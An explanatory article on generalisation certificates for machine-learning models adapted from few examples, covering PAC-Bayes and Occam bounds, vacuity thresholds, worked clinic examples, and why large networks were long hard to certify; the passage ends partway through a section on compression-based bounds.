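# Non-vacuous generalisation certificates for models adapted from few examples

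## What does a generalisation certificate promise, and when is it vacuous?

A generalisation certificate is a computed upper limit on how often a trained machine-learning model will err on new data from the same source as its training data. The limit holds with a stated confidence, typically 95%. Formulas for such limits have existed for decades, but for large neural networks the results were long too high to be useful, especially when there were few training examples. Since 2025, several research groups have obtained useful limits for these networks.

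Suppose a clinic wants software that sorts photographs of the retina into healthy and diseased. Its specialists have labelled 100 photographs. An engineer takes a large image model that somebody else trained, adapts it on the 100 photographs, and finds that it classifies 92 of them correctly. The clinic needs to know the error rate on next month's patients. The score of 92 is a poor guide to that rate, because the engineer tuned the model on the same photographs.

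Medical imaging researchers often work in this setting. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts models trained on tissue slides, retinal photographs and chest X-rays to tasks such as tumour grading and disease detection. *BiomedAP* (2026), a method for the same kind of adaptation, averages 63.57% accuracy over 11 datasets with one labelled example per class. Such an average is little help to a clinic with a single task. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk, 2023) makes this criticism of few-example benchmarks in general, which average over many tasks and leave open how to judge a model on just one.

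### Adapting a model from few examples

A pretrained model is a neural network already trained on a very large general dataset. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The image model CLIP-ViT-B/32 has about 88 million parameters and the language model Mistral-7B has about 7 billion. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of a new task, changing some or all of the parameters.

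With an adapter, the engineer freezes the pretrained parameters and trains only a small added set. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. A rank-8 LoRA update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the frozen matrix.

Model merging starts from several models that others have already fine-tuned on other tasks. The merged model's parameters are a weighted sum of theirs,

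$$\theta_m = \alpha_1\theta_1 + \dots + \alpha_k\theta_k,$$

and in the simplest version the engineer has only the $k$ merging weights $\alpha$ left to learn from the new examples.

Low-shot (or few-shot) learning is any of this with few labelled examples, from a handful per class to a few hundred in all.

### Risk, gap and certificate

Write $D$ for the source of cases, here the probability distribution that generates photographs and their correct labels at this clinic. Nobody knows $D$. The population risk of a model $h$ is its expected error on a fresh case from $D$, and its empirical risk is its average error on the $n$ labelled examples at hand:

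$$L(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x)\neq y\,], \qquad \hat L_S(h) = \frac{\text{number of labelled examples that } h \text{ gets wrong}}{n}.$$

A wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, so both risks are error rates. The clinic's empirical risk is 8%. The difference $L(h)-\hat L_S(h)$ is the generalisation gap.

Empirical risk alone can be completely misleading. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives an extreme example of overfitting, in which a rule stores every training case with its label and answers "no" to everything else. Its empirical risk is zero, but if half of all cases are really "yes" and no case recurs exactly, its population risk is 50%.

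A certificate is a number $C(S)$, computed from the sample $S$, that satisfies

$$\Pr_S\,[\,L(h_S)\le C(S)\,]\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where $h_S$ is the model adapted on $S$ and $\delta$ is a failure probability that the user picks beforehand. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, a tutorial on the family of formulas behind most recent certificates, shows what the user ends up with: a risk of at most 0.12, say, with probability at least 0.99. The certificate minus the empirical risk is the certified gap, the amount that the proof charges for overfitting that may or may not have happened.

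In *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025) merged image models to read handwritten digits and fitted the merging weights on 100 labelled images. In one configuration, the merged model erred on 11.8% of those images, and the certified upper bound on its error was 36.0%. Its error was 13.5% on a large set of further labelled digits, which a clinic would not have. The actual gap between the error on the 100 images and the error on further digits was therefore under 2 percentage points, while the certified gap was about 24.

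So the certificate held by a wide margin. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) set a higher standard in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, where they write that a certificate "will not impress" until it closely follows the error on a test set. They call a learning method self-certified if it uses all the available data both to produce the model and to compute a reasonably tight certificate for it. The clinic would like such a method because it has only 100 photographs.

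### What the 95% refers to

The confidence level refers to the random draw of the 100 photographs. Once the engineer has adapted the model, its population risk and its certificate are both fixed numbers, and the risk, though unknown, is either below the certificate or not. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) states that all the randomness in results of this kind comes from draws of the data, which makes them confidence intervals in the classical sense. If a thousand clinics with the same kind of patients each collected 100 photographs and computed a certificate at $\delta = 0.05$, then on average at most 50 of them would hold a certificate below their model's population risk, and none of those clinics could tell this from its own data.

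No method can bring $\delta$ to zero, because any sample may be unrepresentative. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine a visitor to an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty. The visitor may happen to taste only bad ones and conclude that no papaya is tasty, which is wrong for 70% of them. With five papayas the chance of this is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%, and it shrinks as the visitor tastes more papayas but never reaches zero.

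The limit also applies to an average over patients. A model can meet a 20% certificate and still be wrong about every patient in a group that makes up a tenth of the clinic's intake, provided it is wrong about only 10% of everyone else, since $0.1\times 100\% + 0.9\times 10\% = 19\%$. A doctor therefore cannot read the certificate as a 20% chance that the model is wrong about a particular patient.

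All of this assumes that the labelled examples and the future cases are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that they come independently from one unchanged distribution $D$. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his model, and admits that his own running example, 100 days of weather observations, meets it only approximately. Photographs of a patient's left and right retinas are not independent, so 100 photographs of 50 patients carry less information than the 100 independent cases the formula requires. A new camera or a different mix of patients changes $D$. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies language models that check another model's outputs, and requires a fresh computation after any deployment change that alters the certified distribution.

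### Two thresholds of vacuity

A certificate can be valid but contain no information. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so a certificate is usually called "vacuous" when its error limit is 100% or more. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives a limit above 100% as its example, and Kim and colleagues mention guarantees that the error is below 200%. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022) describes a bound of 2 as "useless but valid".

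Quite modest networks produce such numbers. Alquier considers one that gives a yes-or-no answer about greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels. It has 100 hidden units and 1,000,100 weights, each either +1 or −1. Even if it classifies all $n$ training images correctly, the standard formula at 95% confidence gives an error limit of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}000{,}100\,\ln 2+\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 images, the limit is about 5.9, or 590%. Alquier prints 13.58, apparently an arithmetic error, but the limit is worthless at either value. For a million images, the limit is 0.59.

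The limit of 0.59 is below 1 but still above the 0.5 error expected from a coin toss, because this network has only two possible answers. Rezk, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Model Diffusion for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning*, call certificates above 1 vacuous and those below 1 non-vacuous, but sometimes use a stricter standard that requires the limit to be below the error of random guessing. With $k$ equally frequent classes, guessing errs $(k-1)/k$ of the time: 50% for two classes, 80% for five and 90% for ten. An error limit of 60% is therefore useless for sorting retinas into healthy and diseased, but informative for distinguishing five grades of disease or ten types of tissue.

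Some published certificates fall between the two thresholds. Kim and colleagues used 100 examples to adapt Mistral-7B to a logic puzzle with seven possible answers, and obtained a certificate that its error rate is at most 91.8%. This is non-vacuous in the first sense because it is below 100%, but vacuous in the second because random guessing has an error rate of only 85.7%.

Random guessing is a weak baseline when the classes are unequal, as they often are in medical data. If 90% of the clinic's photographs show healthy eyes, a rule that calls every eye healthy is wrong only 10% of the time. A certificate that bounds the error at 20% beats random guessing but doesn't show that the adapted model is any better than this rule, which would miss every case of disease.

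### Non-vacuous and still useless

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues merged models to recognise the 43 kinds of German traffic sign in a dataset. One certificate gave an upper bound of 81.2% on the error rate. Random guessing among 43 kinds is wrong about 98% of the time, so this certificate is non-vacuous by either test, although a system that misreads four out of five signs would still satisfy it.

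The problem with the traffic-sign result was mostly the model. Its measured error was 67.1%, and no improvement in the proof could have brought a valid limit much below that. The handwritten-digit model was decent, with an error of 13.5%, but the proof was loose. A clinic that can tolerate at most 5% errors could use neither result. Both models would need to learn better, and the digit model would also need a better proof or more data.

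### Why few examples make it hardest

The certified gap grows with the range of models that the learning method could have produced from the sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. *Benefits of Additive Noise* uses this to compare formulas by roughly how many training examples each needs before it stops being vacuous. By that measure, Alquier's small network needs about 347,000 images, all correctly classified, before its limit drops below 100%, and about 1.39 million before it drops below 50%, compared with the clinic's 100 images.

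Even an engineer who learns nothing from the sample pays for its size. Suppose the clinic had settled on a finished model beforehand and used its labelled photographs only to check it. A simple formula that both Langford and Alquier give puts the allowance for bad luck at $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. At 95% confidence this comes to

- 27 percentage points for 20 examples,
- 12 points for 100,
- 4 points for 1,000,
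- 1 point for 10,000.

Halving the allowance for bad luck in the sample takes four times as many examples. Sharper formulas do better when the observed error is close to zero, but the general pattern remains. Anything the engineer learns from the same photographs adds a second allowance, for learning, and for a network with millions of adjustable parameters this has usually been much larger than everything else in the bound. Setting some photographs aside for testing avoids the second allowance but leaves fewer to learn from. Merging weights, fixed sets of adapters and compressed updates all aim to reduce the allowance for learning but don't change the allowance for bad luck.

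### Two other kinds of certification

Certified robustness guarantees, for a particular input such as a photograph, that no change up to a stated size will alter the model's answer. Kim and colleagues list robustness to adversarial inputs as a separate facet of trustworthiness, and neither certified robustness nor a generalisation certificate implies the other. A model that calls every retina healthy is perfectly robust, because its answer never changes, but it misses every diseased retina. A model with a low population risk may still fail on images that an attacker has altered by a few pixels, since such images do not come from $D$. Lamb and colleagues allow the certified distribution to include adversarial prompts, provided that certification and deployment draw on the same mix. The certificate then covers attacks of the kinds and at the rates found in that mix, but only on average and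 not in the worst case.

A generalisation certificate is a number that anyone with the model and the data can compute, whereas regulatory certification is an authority's decision that a product may be sold or used. The two are easy to confuse because researchers in this field motivate their work by high-stakes uses. Rezk and colleagues write that accuracy guarantees may be necessary "for ethical or legal reasons", and the lay summary in a later version of their work, *Weight-Space Learning for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning*, argues that in medicine or law it is not enough for a model to work "usually". A regulator could consider a computed error limit as one piece of evidence, but the limit doesn't show which errors harm patients or whether staff will use the software only on the kind of patient that the sample represents.

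## How is a certificate calculated from the training data?

The calculation adds an allowance to the empirical risk. This allowance grows with the freedom the engineer had in choosing the model, so the simplest case is when the engineer had none.

### One model, settled beforehand

If the clinic settles on a model $h$ before anyone looks at its photographs, the only allowance is the one for bad luck, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The errors on the $n$ photographs are then independent, each with mean $L(h)$, and the inequality limits the chance that their average falls far below that mean:

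$$\Pr_S\,[\,L(h)\ge \hat L_S(h)+s\,]\ \le\ e^{-2ns^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ gives the allowance $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, or 12 percentage points for the clinic.

Alquier's proof uses Markov's inequality: a non-negative random quantity with mean $m$ exceeds $m/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. This bound is crude by itself but powerful when applied to the exponential $e^{tn(L(h)-\hat L_S(h))}$, which is very large whenever the model performs much better on the sample than it does in general. The mean of this exponential is at most $e^{nt^2/8}$, so very large values must be rare, and choosing $t=4s$ gives Hoeffding's inequality. The proof of the PAC-Bayes bounds uses the same method.

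### Choosing a model on the same data

Hoeffding's inequality does not cover a model that the engineer picked because it did well on the sample. Suppose a thousand models each label photographs by tossing a coin, on a task where half the eyes are diseased. Each model has a 0.6% chance of making 37 errors or fewer on 100 photographs, but the chance that at least one of them does so is 99.8%. An engineer who picks the best model and applies the single-model formula will therefore almost always report an error limit of about 49% or lower, although the model's population risk is 50%. The limit is stated with 95% confidence but holds only about 0.2% of the time. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each, when there are so many poor archers that one of them will probably hit the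 bullseye.

The usual repair is the union bound, which uses the fact that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. If the engineer has $M$ candidate models, fixed before seeing the sample, and allows each a failure probability of $\delta/M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every candidate satisfies

$$L(h)\ \le\ \hat L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

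Since the limit holds for all $M$ models at once, it holds for whichever one the engineer picks, by whatever rule. For 100 examples and $\delta=0.05$ the certified gap is

- 16.3 percentage points for 10 candidates,
- 22.3 points for 1,000,
- 29.0 points for a million.

With the gap for 1,000 candidates, the best coin-tosser's true error rate exceeds its limit only if it makes 27 errors or fewer. The chance that any of the thousand does so is about 0.2%.

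The gap grows slowly with $M$ because $M$ enters through its logarithm. But $M$ counts every model that the engineer could have picked, including those that nobody tried, and for a neural network this number is enormous. For Alquier's network with 1,000,100 binary weights, $M=2^{1{,}000{,}100}$ and the formula gives a limit of 590%. The formula also ignores similarities between models. Models that give nearly the same answers tend to do misleadingly well on the same samples, so adding up their separate chances of failure overstates the chance that at least one fails.

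### Unequal weights and description length

Nothing forces the engineer to divide $\delta$ equally. Seldin calls it a "confidence budget", and the engineer can give model $h$ the share $\delta P(h)$ for any non-negative weights $P(h)$ that add up to at most 1. The union bound then gives, for all models at once,

$$L(h)\ \le\ \hat L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

This is often called the Occam bound. A model with weight ½ costs 0.7 nats and a model with a weight of one in a million costs 13.8. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and one bit is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ nats.)

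The weights can come from a code that writes each model as a string of bits, with no model's string being the beginning of another's. If $b$ is the length of a model's string, the weights $2^{-b}$ add up to at most 1. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, uses this to turn description length into a bound, in which a model that takes $b$ bits to write down has a penalty of $b\ln 2$ nats. If the end of a string can't be recognised from the string itself, the engineer must also encode its length, which adds to the penalty. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses a penalty of $b\ln 2+2\ln b$.

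For 100 examples, a 10-bit description gives a certified gap of 22 percentage points and a 100-bit description gives 60. At 285 bits the gap passes 100 points, so this formula gives a useful certificate only if everything the engineer learned from the photographs fits into roughly 35 characters of plain text. Anything that existed before the sample does not count towards this length, so the description can start from a pretrained network and include only the changes to it.

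McAllester's example of a sparse model shows how much a good code can shorten a model's description. A model with a million adjustable parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes about 5.5 million nats to write out in full. If only three parameters are nonzero, the engineer can state how many are nonzero, then give the position and value of each, in about 72 nats. With 100 examples, the gap is still 61 percentage points.

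### From single models to distributions

Parameters that vary continuously don't fit this scheme, because a continuous distribution gives every single model a weight of zero and $\ln(1/0)$ is infinite. The engineer could round the parameters. PAC-Bayes bounds offer another way. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The engineer fixes a prior $P$ over models before seeing the sample and afterwards delivers a posterior $Q$, which is also a distribution over models. The cost of learning is the KL divergence between them,

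$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right],$$

which is zero if $Q=P$ and grows as $Q$ concentrates on models that $P$ considered unlikely.

The penalty is therefore smaller when $Q$ is spread over equally good candidates than when it picks one. Suppose 1,000 candidates have equal prior weight and 100 of them tie for the best score. Picking one gives a penalty of $\ln 1{,}000=6.9$ nats, while spreading $Q$ evenly over all 100 gives $\ln 10=2.3$ nats. Seldin describes this as avoiding selection where the data give no reason to select.

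For neural networks, $P$ and $Q$ are usually Gaussian, so $Q$ is a central setting of the parameters plus random noise. If both have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. Moving one parameter one standard deviation from $P$'s centre adds half a nat, and moving 20 parameters that far adds 10. Making $Q$ less noisy than $P$ also increases the divergence. By the general formula in Alquier's tutorial, giving $Q$ a tenth of $P$'s standard deviation adds 1.8 nats per parameter, even if the centre hasn't moved. The engineer therefore wants $Q$ to have as much noise as possible without the network making more errors.

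### The two PAC-Bayes bounds

Write $L(Q)$ and $\hat L(Q)$ for the population risk and empirical risk averaged over models drawn from $Q$. The simpler of the two bounds that Kim and colleagues use holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $Q$ at once:

$$L(Q)\ \le\ \hat L(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The divergence replaces $\ln M$ as the penalty for learning. The term $\ln(n/\delta)$ grows with the confidence level, and raising that level from 95% to 99% adds 1.6 nats. The term also includes an extra $\ln n$, which comes from the method of proof.

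The tighter bound, named after Matthias Seeger, measures the distance between the two risks differently:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(p\|q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The small kl is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at least $2(q-p)^2$. Substituting this bound into the Seeger form gives the square-root form, so the Seeger form is never worse. Andreas Maurer later sharpened the right-hand side of the Seeger form to $(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta))/n$, the version used in most recent work.

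Because both bounds hold for every $Q$ at once, the engineer can search for the $Q$ with the lowest certificate, and that certificate is still valid. The search trades off training error against divergence.

Another well-known version, due to Olivier Catoni, has no term in $n$ next to $\ln(1/\delta)$ but contains a number $\beta>0$ that the engineer must fix before seeing the sample:

$$L(Q)\ \le\ \frac{1-\exp\!\big(-\beta\hat L(Q)-\tfrac1n(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\tfrac1\delta)\big)}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

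### Why the Seeger form holds

The proof in Seldin's textbook, which yields Maurer's version, replaces the union bound with an inequality called change of measure. For any function $f$ of the models and any $Q$,

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[f(h)]\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln \mathbb E_{h\sim P}\big[e^{f(h)}\big].$$

This is easiest to see if $Q$ puts all its weight on one model $h$. The average of $e^f$ under $P$ is at least $P(h)e^{f(h)}$, because that is one of the terms in the average. Taking logarithms gives $f(h)\le\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\mathbb E_P[e^f]$, and $\ln\frac1{P(h)}$ is the divergence of this $Q$ from $P$.

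Now take $f(h)=n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L_S(h)\|L(h))$, which is large when the sample misrepresents $h$. The change of measure bounds the average of $f$ under every $Q$ by means of a single random number, $X=\mathbb E_{h\sim P}[e^{f(h)}]$, which doesn't depend on $Q$. For any one fixed model the mean of $e^{f(h)}$ over random samples is at most $2\sqrt n$. Averaging over the prior doesn't change this, so the mean of $X$ is at most $2\sqrt n$ as well. Markov's inequality then gives $X\le 2\sqrt n/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. When that happens, every $Q$ satisfies

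$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\big[n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L_S(h)\|L(h))\big]\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}.$$

The last step moves the average inside the kl, which cannot increase the left-hand side because kl is convex. The proof applies its failure probability only once, to $X$, regardless of the number of models, so it works even for infinitely many.

### Solving for the certificate

The square-root form gives the certificate directly. In the Seeger form, the unknown $L(Q)$ is inside the kl, and no formula solves for it in general. The engineer therefore computes the right-hand side, $B$, and searches for the largest $q$ with $\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(Q)\|q)\le B$. As $q$ rises from $\hat L(Q)$ towards 1, the kl rises steadily from zero without limit, so it equals $B$ at exactly one value of $q$ in this range.

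Kim and colleagues use Newton's method to find the error rate at which the kl equals $B$, and Seldin suggests binary search. Suppose the training error is 8%, as at the clinic, and $B=0.0768$. Binary search starts with the range from 0.08 to 1. At the midpoint, 0.54, the kl is 0.485, which is above $B$. It is still above $B$ at 0.31, where it is 0.156, but falls below it at 0.195, where it is 0.052. The answer is therefore between 0.195 and 0.31, and further halving narrows it to about 0.227. Ten halvings locate it to within a tenth of a percentage point, and the engineer reports the upper end of the remaining interval to be safe.

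If the training error is zero there is a shortcut, because $\mathrm{kl}(0\|q)=-\ln(1-q)$ and the certificate is simply $1-e^{-B}$.

Explicit approximations make it easier to train a network to minimise its own certificate, but they are looser than the numerical solution. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) proposes two improved approximations, one of which is $\hat L(Q)+B+\sqrt{2\hat L(Q)B}$. In the example above, it gives 26.8%, while the numerical solution gives 22.7%.

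The following certificates are for $n=100$ and $\delta=0.05$.

| KL divergence (nats) | Training error 0%: square-root form | Training error 0%: Seeger form | Training error 8%: square-root form | Training error 8%: Seeger form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.6% | 7.4% | 27.6% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 29.8% | 16.3% | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| 100 | 73.7% | 66.3% | 81.7% | 76.8% |

The top row describes an engineer who learned nothing from the sample, so $Q=P$. The square-root form adds $\sqrt{\ln(2{,}000)/198}=0.196$ to the training error, whatever that error is. If the training error is zero, the Seeger form gives a bound of $1-e^{-0.0768}=0.074$. Maurer's constants would lower this to 0.058.

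The Seeger form improves most on the square-root form when the model makes no training errors. Getting 100 out of 100 examples right is strong evidence against a high error rate, because even a model that errs 10% of the time would almost never do so. With no training errors and zero divergence, the ratio between the two certificates grows with more data. The square-root certificate is 2.7 times as high as the Seeger certificate for 100 examples and about seven times as high for 1,000 (7.0% against 1.0%). At a training error of 50%, still with zero divergence, the difference shrinks to less than one percentage point.

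### The promise concerns a Gibbs predictor

Both PAC-Bayes bounds limit $L(Q)$, the average error rate of models drawn from $Q$. This is the error rate of the Gibbs predictor, which draws a new model from $Q$ for each case. A clinic using this predictor could submit the same photograph twice and get two different answers.

Engineers often prefer to deploy the single model at the centre of $Q$. McAllester describes this as the practice for linear classifiers, but the bound doesn't cover that model, which could be better or worse than the average. The bound can be extended to a vote of all the models, weighted by $Q$. Whenever the vote is wrong, models with at least half of the weight must be wrong, so the vote's population risk is at most twice that of the Gibbs predictor. A certificate of 22.7% for the Gibbs predictor becomes 45.4% for the vote, although voting often reduces errors in practice.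 Alquier also gives a bound for a model drawn from $Q$ once and then kept. Its confidence level accounts for the randomness of both the draw and the sample.

The training error of a Gibbs predictor is an average over infinitely many models, so the engineer has to estimate it by sampling. García-Pérez and colleagues drew 150,000 models from $Q$. The estimate needs its own upper confidence limit. *Bound to Disagree* reproduces a nested formula from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues that first replaces the estimate with this limit and then applies Maurer's version of the Seeger form. If the sampled models have an average error of 8% and the engineer accepts a 1% chance that the limit is too low, the limit is about 0.2 percentage points above the estimate with 150,000 draws and nearly 12 points above it with 100.

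If the set of models is finite, $Q$ can be a point mass, which puts all its weight on the chosen model $h$. Every draw then returns $h$, so the certificate applies to a single deterministic model. The divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, or $\ln M$ if all $M$ models have equal prior weight. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a study of language models trained on human feedback, applies this to the choice between $M$ saved versions of a model.

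For a point mass, PAC-Bayes gives a slightly looser bound than the Occam bound. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) shows that Maurer's version has an extra term of $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ compared with the corresponding Occam bound. This term is 3 nats for 100 examples. If the engineer picks one of 1,000 models and it makes no training errors, the certificate is 12.1% with the term and 9.4% without it. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, trace the question of whether the term can be removed from PAC-Bayes to a problem Langford posed in 2002.

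### Why the prior must not depend on the certifying sample

Suppose an engineer trains a model, sets $P$ equal to the resulting $Q$, and reports a divergence of zero. With no training errors on 100 photographs, the Seeger form would give 7.4%. The engineer could get the same figure for a rule that only memorises the training cases, even though its population risk can be 50%. This calculation is invalid because the prior depends on the sample. When the proof averages over the prior, it uses the fact that the mean of $e^{f(h)}$ is at most $2\sqrt n$ for a model fixed before the sample is drawn, and a prior that favours models suited to that sample breaks this condition.

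The prior doesn't have to be correct or express anyone's beliefs. A badly chosen prior makes the certificate higher but not invalid. An engineer may try several priors and report the best result, provided they divide the failure probability among the priors. For 20 priors, this adds a penalty of $\ln 20 \approx 3$ nats.

An engineer can use a data-dependent prior by splitting the sample. They train on one part, centre $P$ on the result, and compute the bound on the remaining examples, for which $P$ counts as fixed in advance. Alquier credits the idea to Seeger. Kim and colleagues use it for some of their certificates. Because the prior is near a good model, $Q$ does not have to move as far from it, but the bound uses a smaller $n$.

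If the clinic's model makes no training errors with or without a split, splitting the sample into two halves of 50 gives a certificate of at least 13.1%, even at zero divergence. The full sample gives the same figure at a divergence of 6.4 nats, so splitting can help only if the divergence from the original prior would be larger than this. For example, if splitting reduces the divergence from 20 nats to 1, the certificate falls from 24.3% to 14.9%.

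Alquier also describes a method by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy that lets the prior use the whole sample. The method requires differential privacy, which means that replacing any one example can change the probability of any outcome only by a small factor. The bound grows with that factor. García-Pérez and colleagues leave data-dependent priors out of their work because they consider them equivalent to an ordinary train–test split on harder tasks.

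### The Seeger form never exceeds 100%

With 100 examples, no training errors and a divergence of 1,000 nats, the square-root form gives 226%, which is vacuous. The Seeger form gives 99.996%. Its value is found by searching numerically for $q$ between the training error and 1, so it can't exceed 100%, however large the network or small the sample. A Seeger certificate below 100% is therefore not informative in itself. The useful comparison is with the error rate of guessing, or of always giving the most common answer.

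That comparison limits how much information the posterior can take from the photographs. If the clinic's two classes are equally common and the training error is 8%, the Seeger form stays below 50% only while the divergence is under about 33 nats, which is 48 bits, or six characters of plain text.

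## Why were large networks hard to certify, and what made it possible?

The first non-vacuous certificates for neural networks with more parameters than training examples date from 2017. Earlier formulas computed the certified gap from everything a network could have learned, and researchers had just shown that large networks can learn almost anything, including nonsense.

### Networks that memorise random labels

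In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again. One network with 1.65 million parameters classified every training photograph correctly both times. Its error on new photographs was 14% after training on the true labels and 90%, the same as guessing, after training on the random ones.

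This rules out useful certificates that compute the certified gap only from the network's design, the training method and the number of photographs. These were the same in both runs, so the gap is the same too. To be valid for the random labels, it must be at least 90 percentage points. The certified error for the true labels is then also at least 90%, although the network errs on only 14% of new photographs.

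The best-known measure of this kind is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a network can label in every possible way. It is typically at least as large as the number of parameters, and the certified gap grows roughly as the square root of the VC dimension divided by $n$. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) lists the best known upper limits on the VC dimension for several networks trained on 55,000 images, and these range from 26 million to 187 million. Even the lowest limit gives $\sqrt{26{,}000{,}000/55{,}000}\approx 22$, or a gap of about 2,200 percentage points, before any constants.

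The usual safeguards against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights, don't explain why large networks generalise well. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks without them on CIFAR-10, the error on new photographs rose only from 11% to 14%. With the safeguards on, a network still learned about 90% of the random labels on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the learning algorithm generalises well even though its class of models is not simple.

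### The limits of uniform convergence

Most generalisation bounds for neural networks rely on uniform convergence, which means that, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of possible samples, every model in a class has an empirical risk within $\epsilon$ of its population risk. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs cases in which this approach fails even when the class contains only the models that training produces on real data, and excludes those that memorise noise.

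Their simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. A few coordinates of each input carry the label, and a much larger number, far more than there are training examples, are random noise. The classifier adds up a score and answers according to its sign. One step of training gives it weights that fit both the signal and the noise of the training examples. Working through their formulas, with positive scores counting as correct:

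- on a new case, the signal contributes 4 and the noise almost nothing, so the answer is right;
- on a training example, the noise contributes about 32 more, because the weights contain that example's own noise;
- on a training example with its noise reversed, the score is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the answer is wrong.

The classifier therefore has a tiny population risk but misclassifies every example in the noise-reversed copy of its training sample. That copy is as likely a sample as the original, because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound can fail on a fraction $\delta$ of samples, but these must be the same samples for every classifier, so they can't include every classifier's bad sample. The smallest valid $\epsilon$ is then close to 1, even for a class that contains only accurate classifiers.

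Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, even though its test error was low and fell as the training set grew.

All of this is consistent with the classical theorem that classification problems are learnable only if uniform convergence holds. Learnability requires success on every possible distribution, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can still fail to explain one algorithm's success on one distribution.

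The argument extends to PAC-Bayes bounds applied to the network as training left it. It doesn't cover training with an explicit penalty on the weights, or a network that the engineer changes before certifying it. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters, low error and a non-vacuous bound, but that bound can't be transferred to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that earlier work succeeded because compression or added noise removed the equivalent of the noise weights. Being unable to transfer the bound is a serious limit for a theorist who wants to explain ordinary training, but a clinic can deploy the changed network if it is accurate enough.

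### Adding noise and optimising the bound

Dziugaite and Roy made such a change using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with the task reduced to telling 0–4 from 5–9. After ordinary training on 55,000 images, they turned each network into a Gibbs predictor by adding Gaussian noise to every weight. They then used gradient descent to adjust the centre and amount of noise for each weight to minimise a version of the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights.

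They hypothesised that training finds good solutions surrounded by many others that are nearly as good. Such a solution tolerates a lot of noise, which keeps the KL divergence low. For networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, the certified error was between 16.1% and 22.3%, at 96.5% confidence. The noisy networks' measured error was only about 3%, so the certificates were loose, but still far below the 50% error expected from guessing.

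### Compressing the network

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) based their bound on description length instead. They deleted two-thirds of the parameters of MobileNet, an image network designed for phones, and restricted the rest to a short list of values. The compressed network took up 452 KiB. Because it also tolerated some noise in its weights, its effective size for the bound was 350 KiB.

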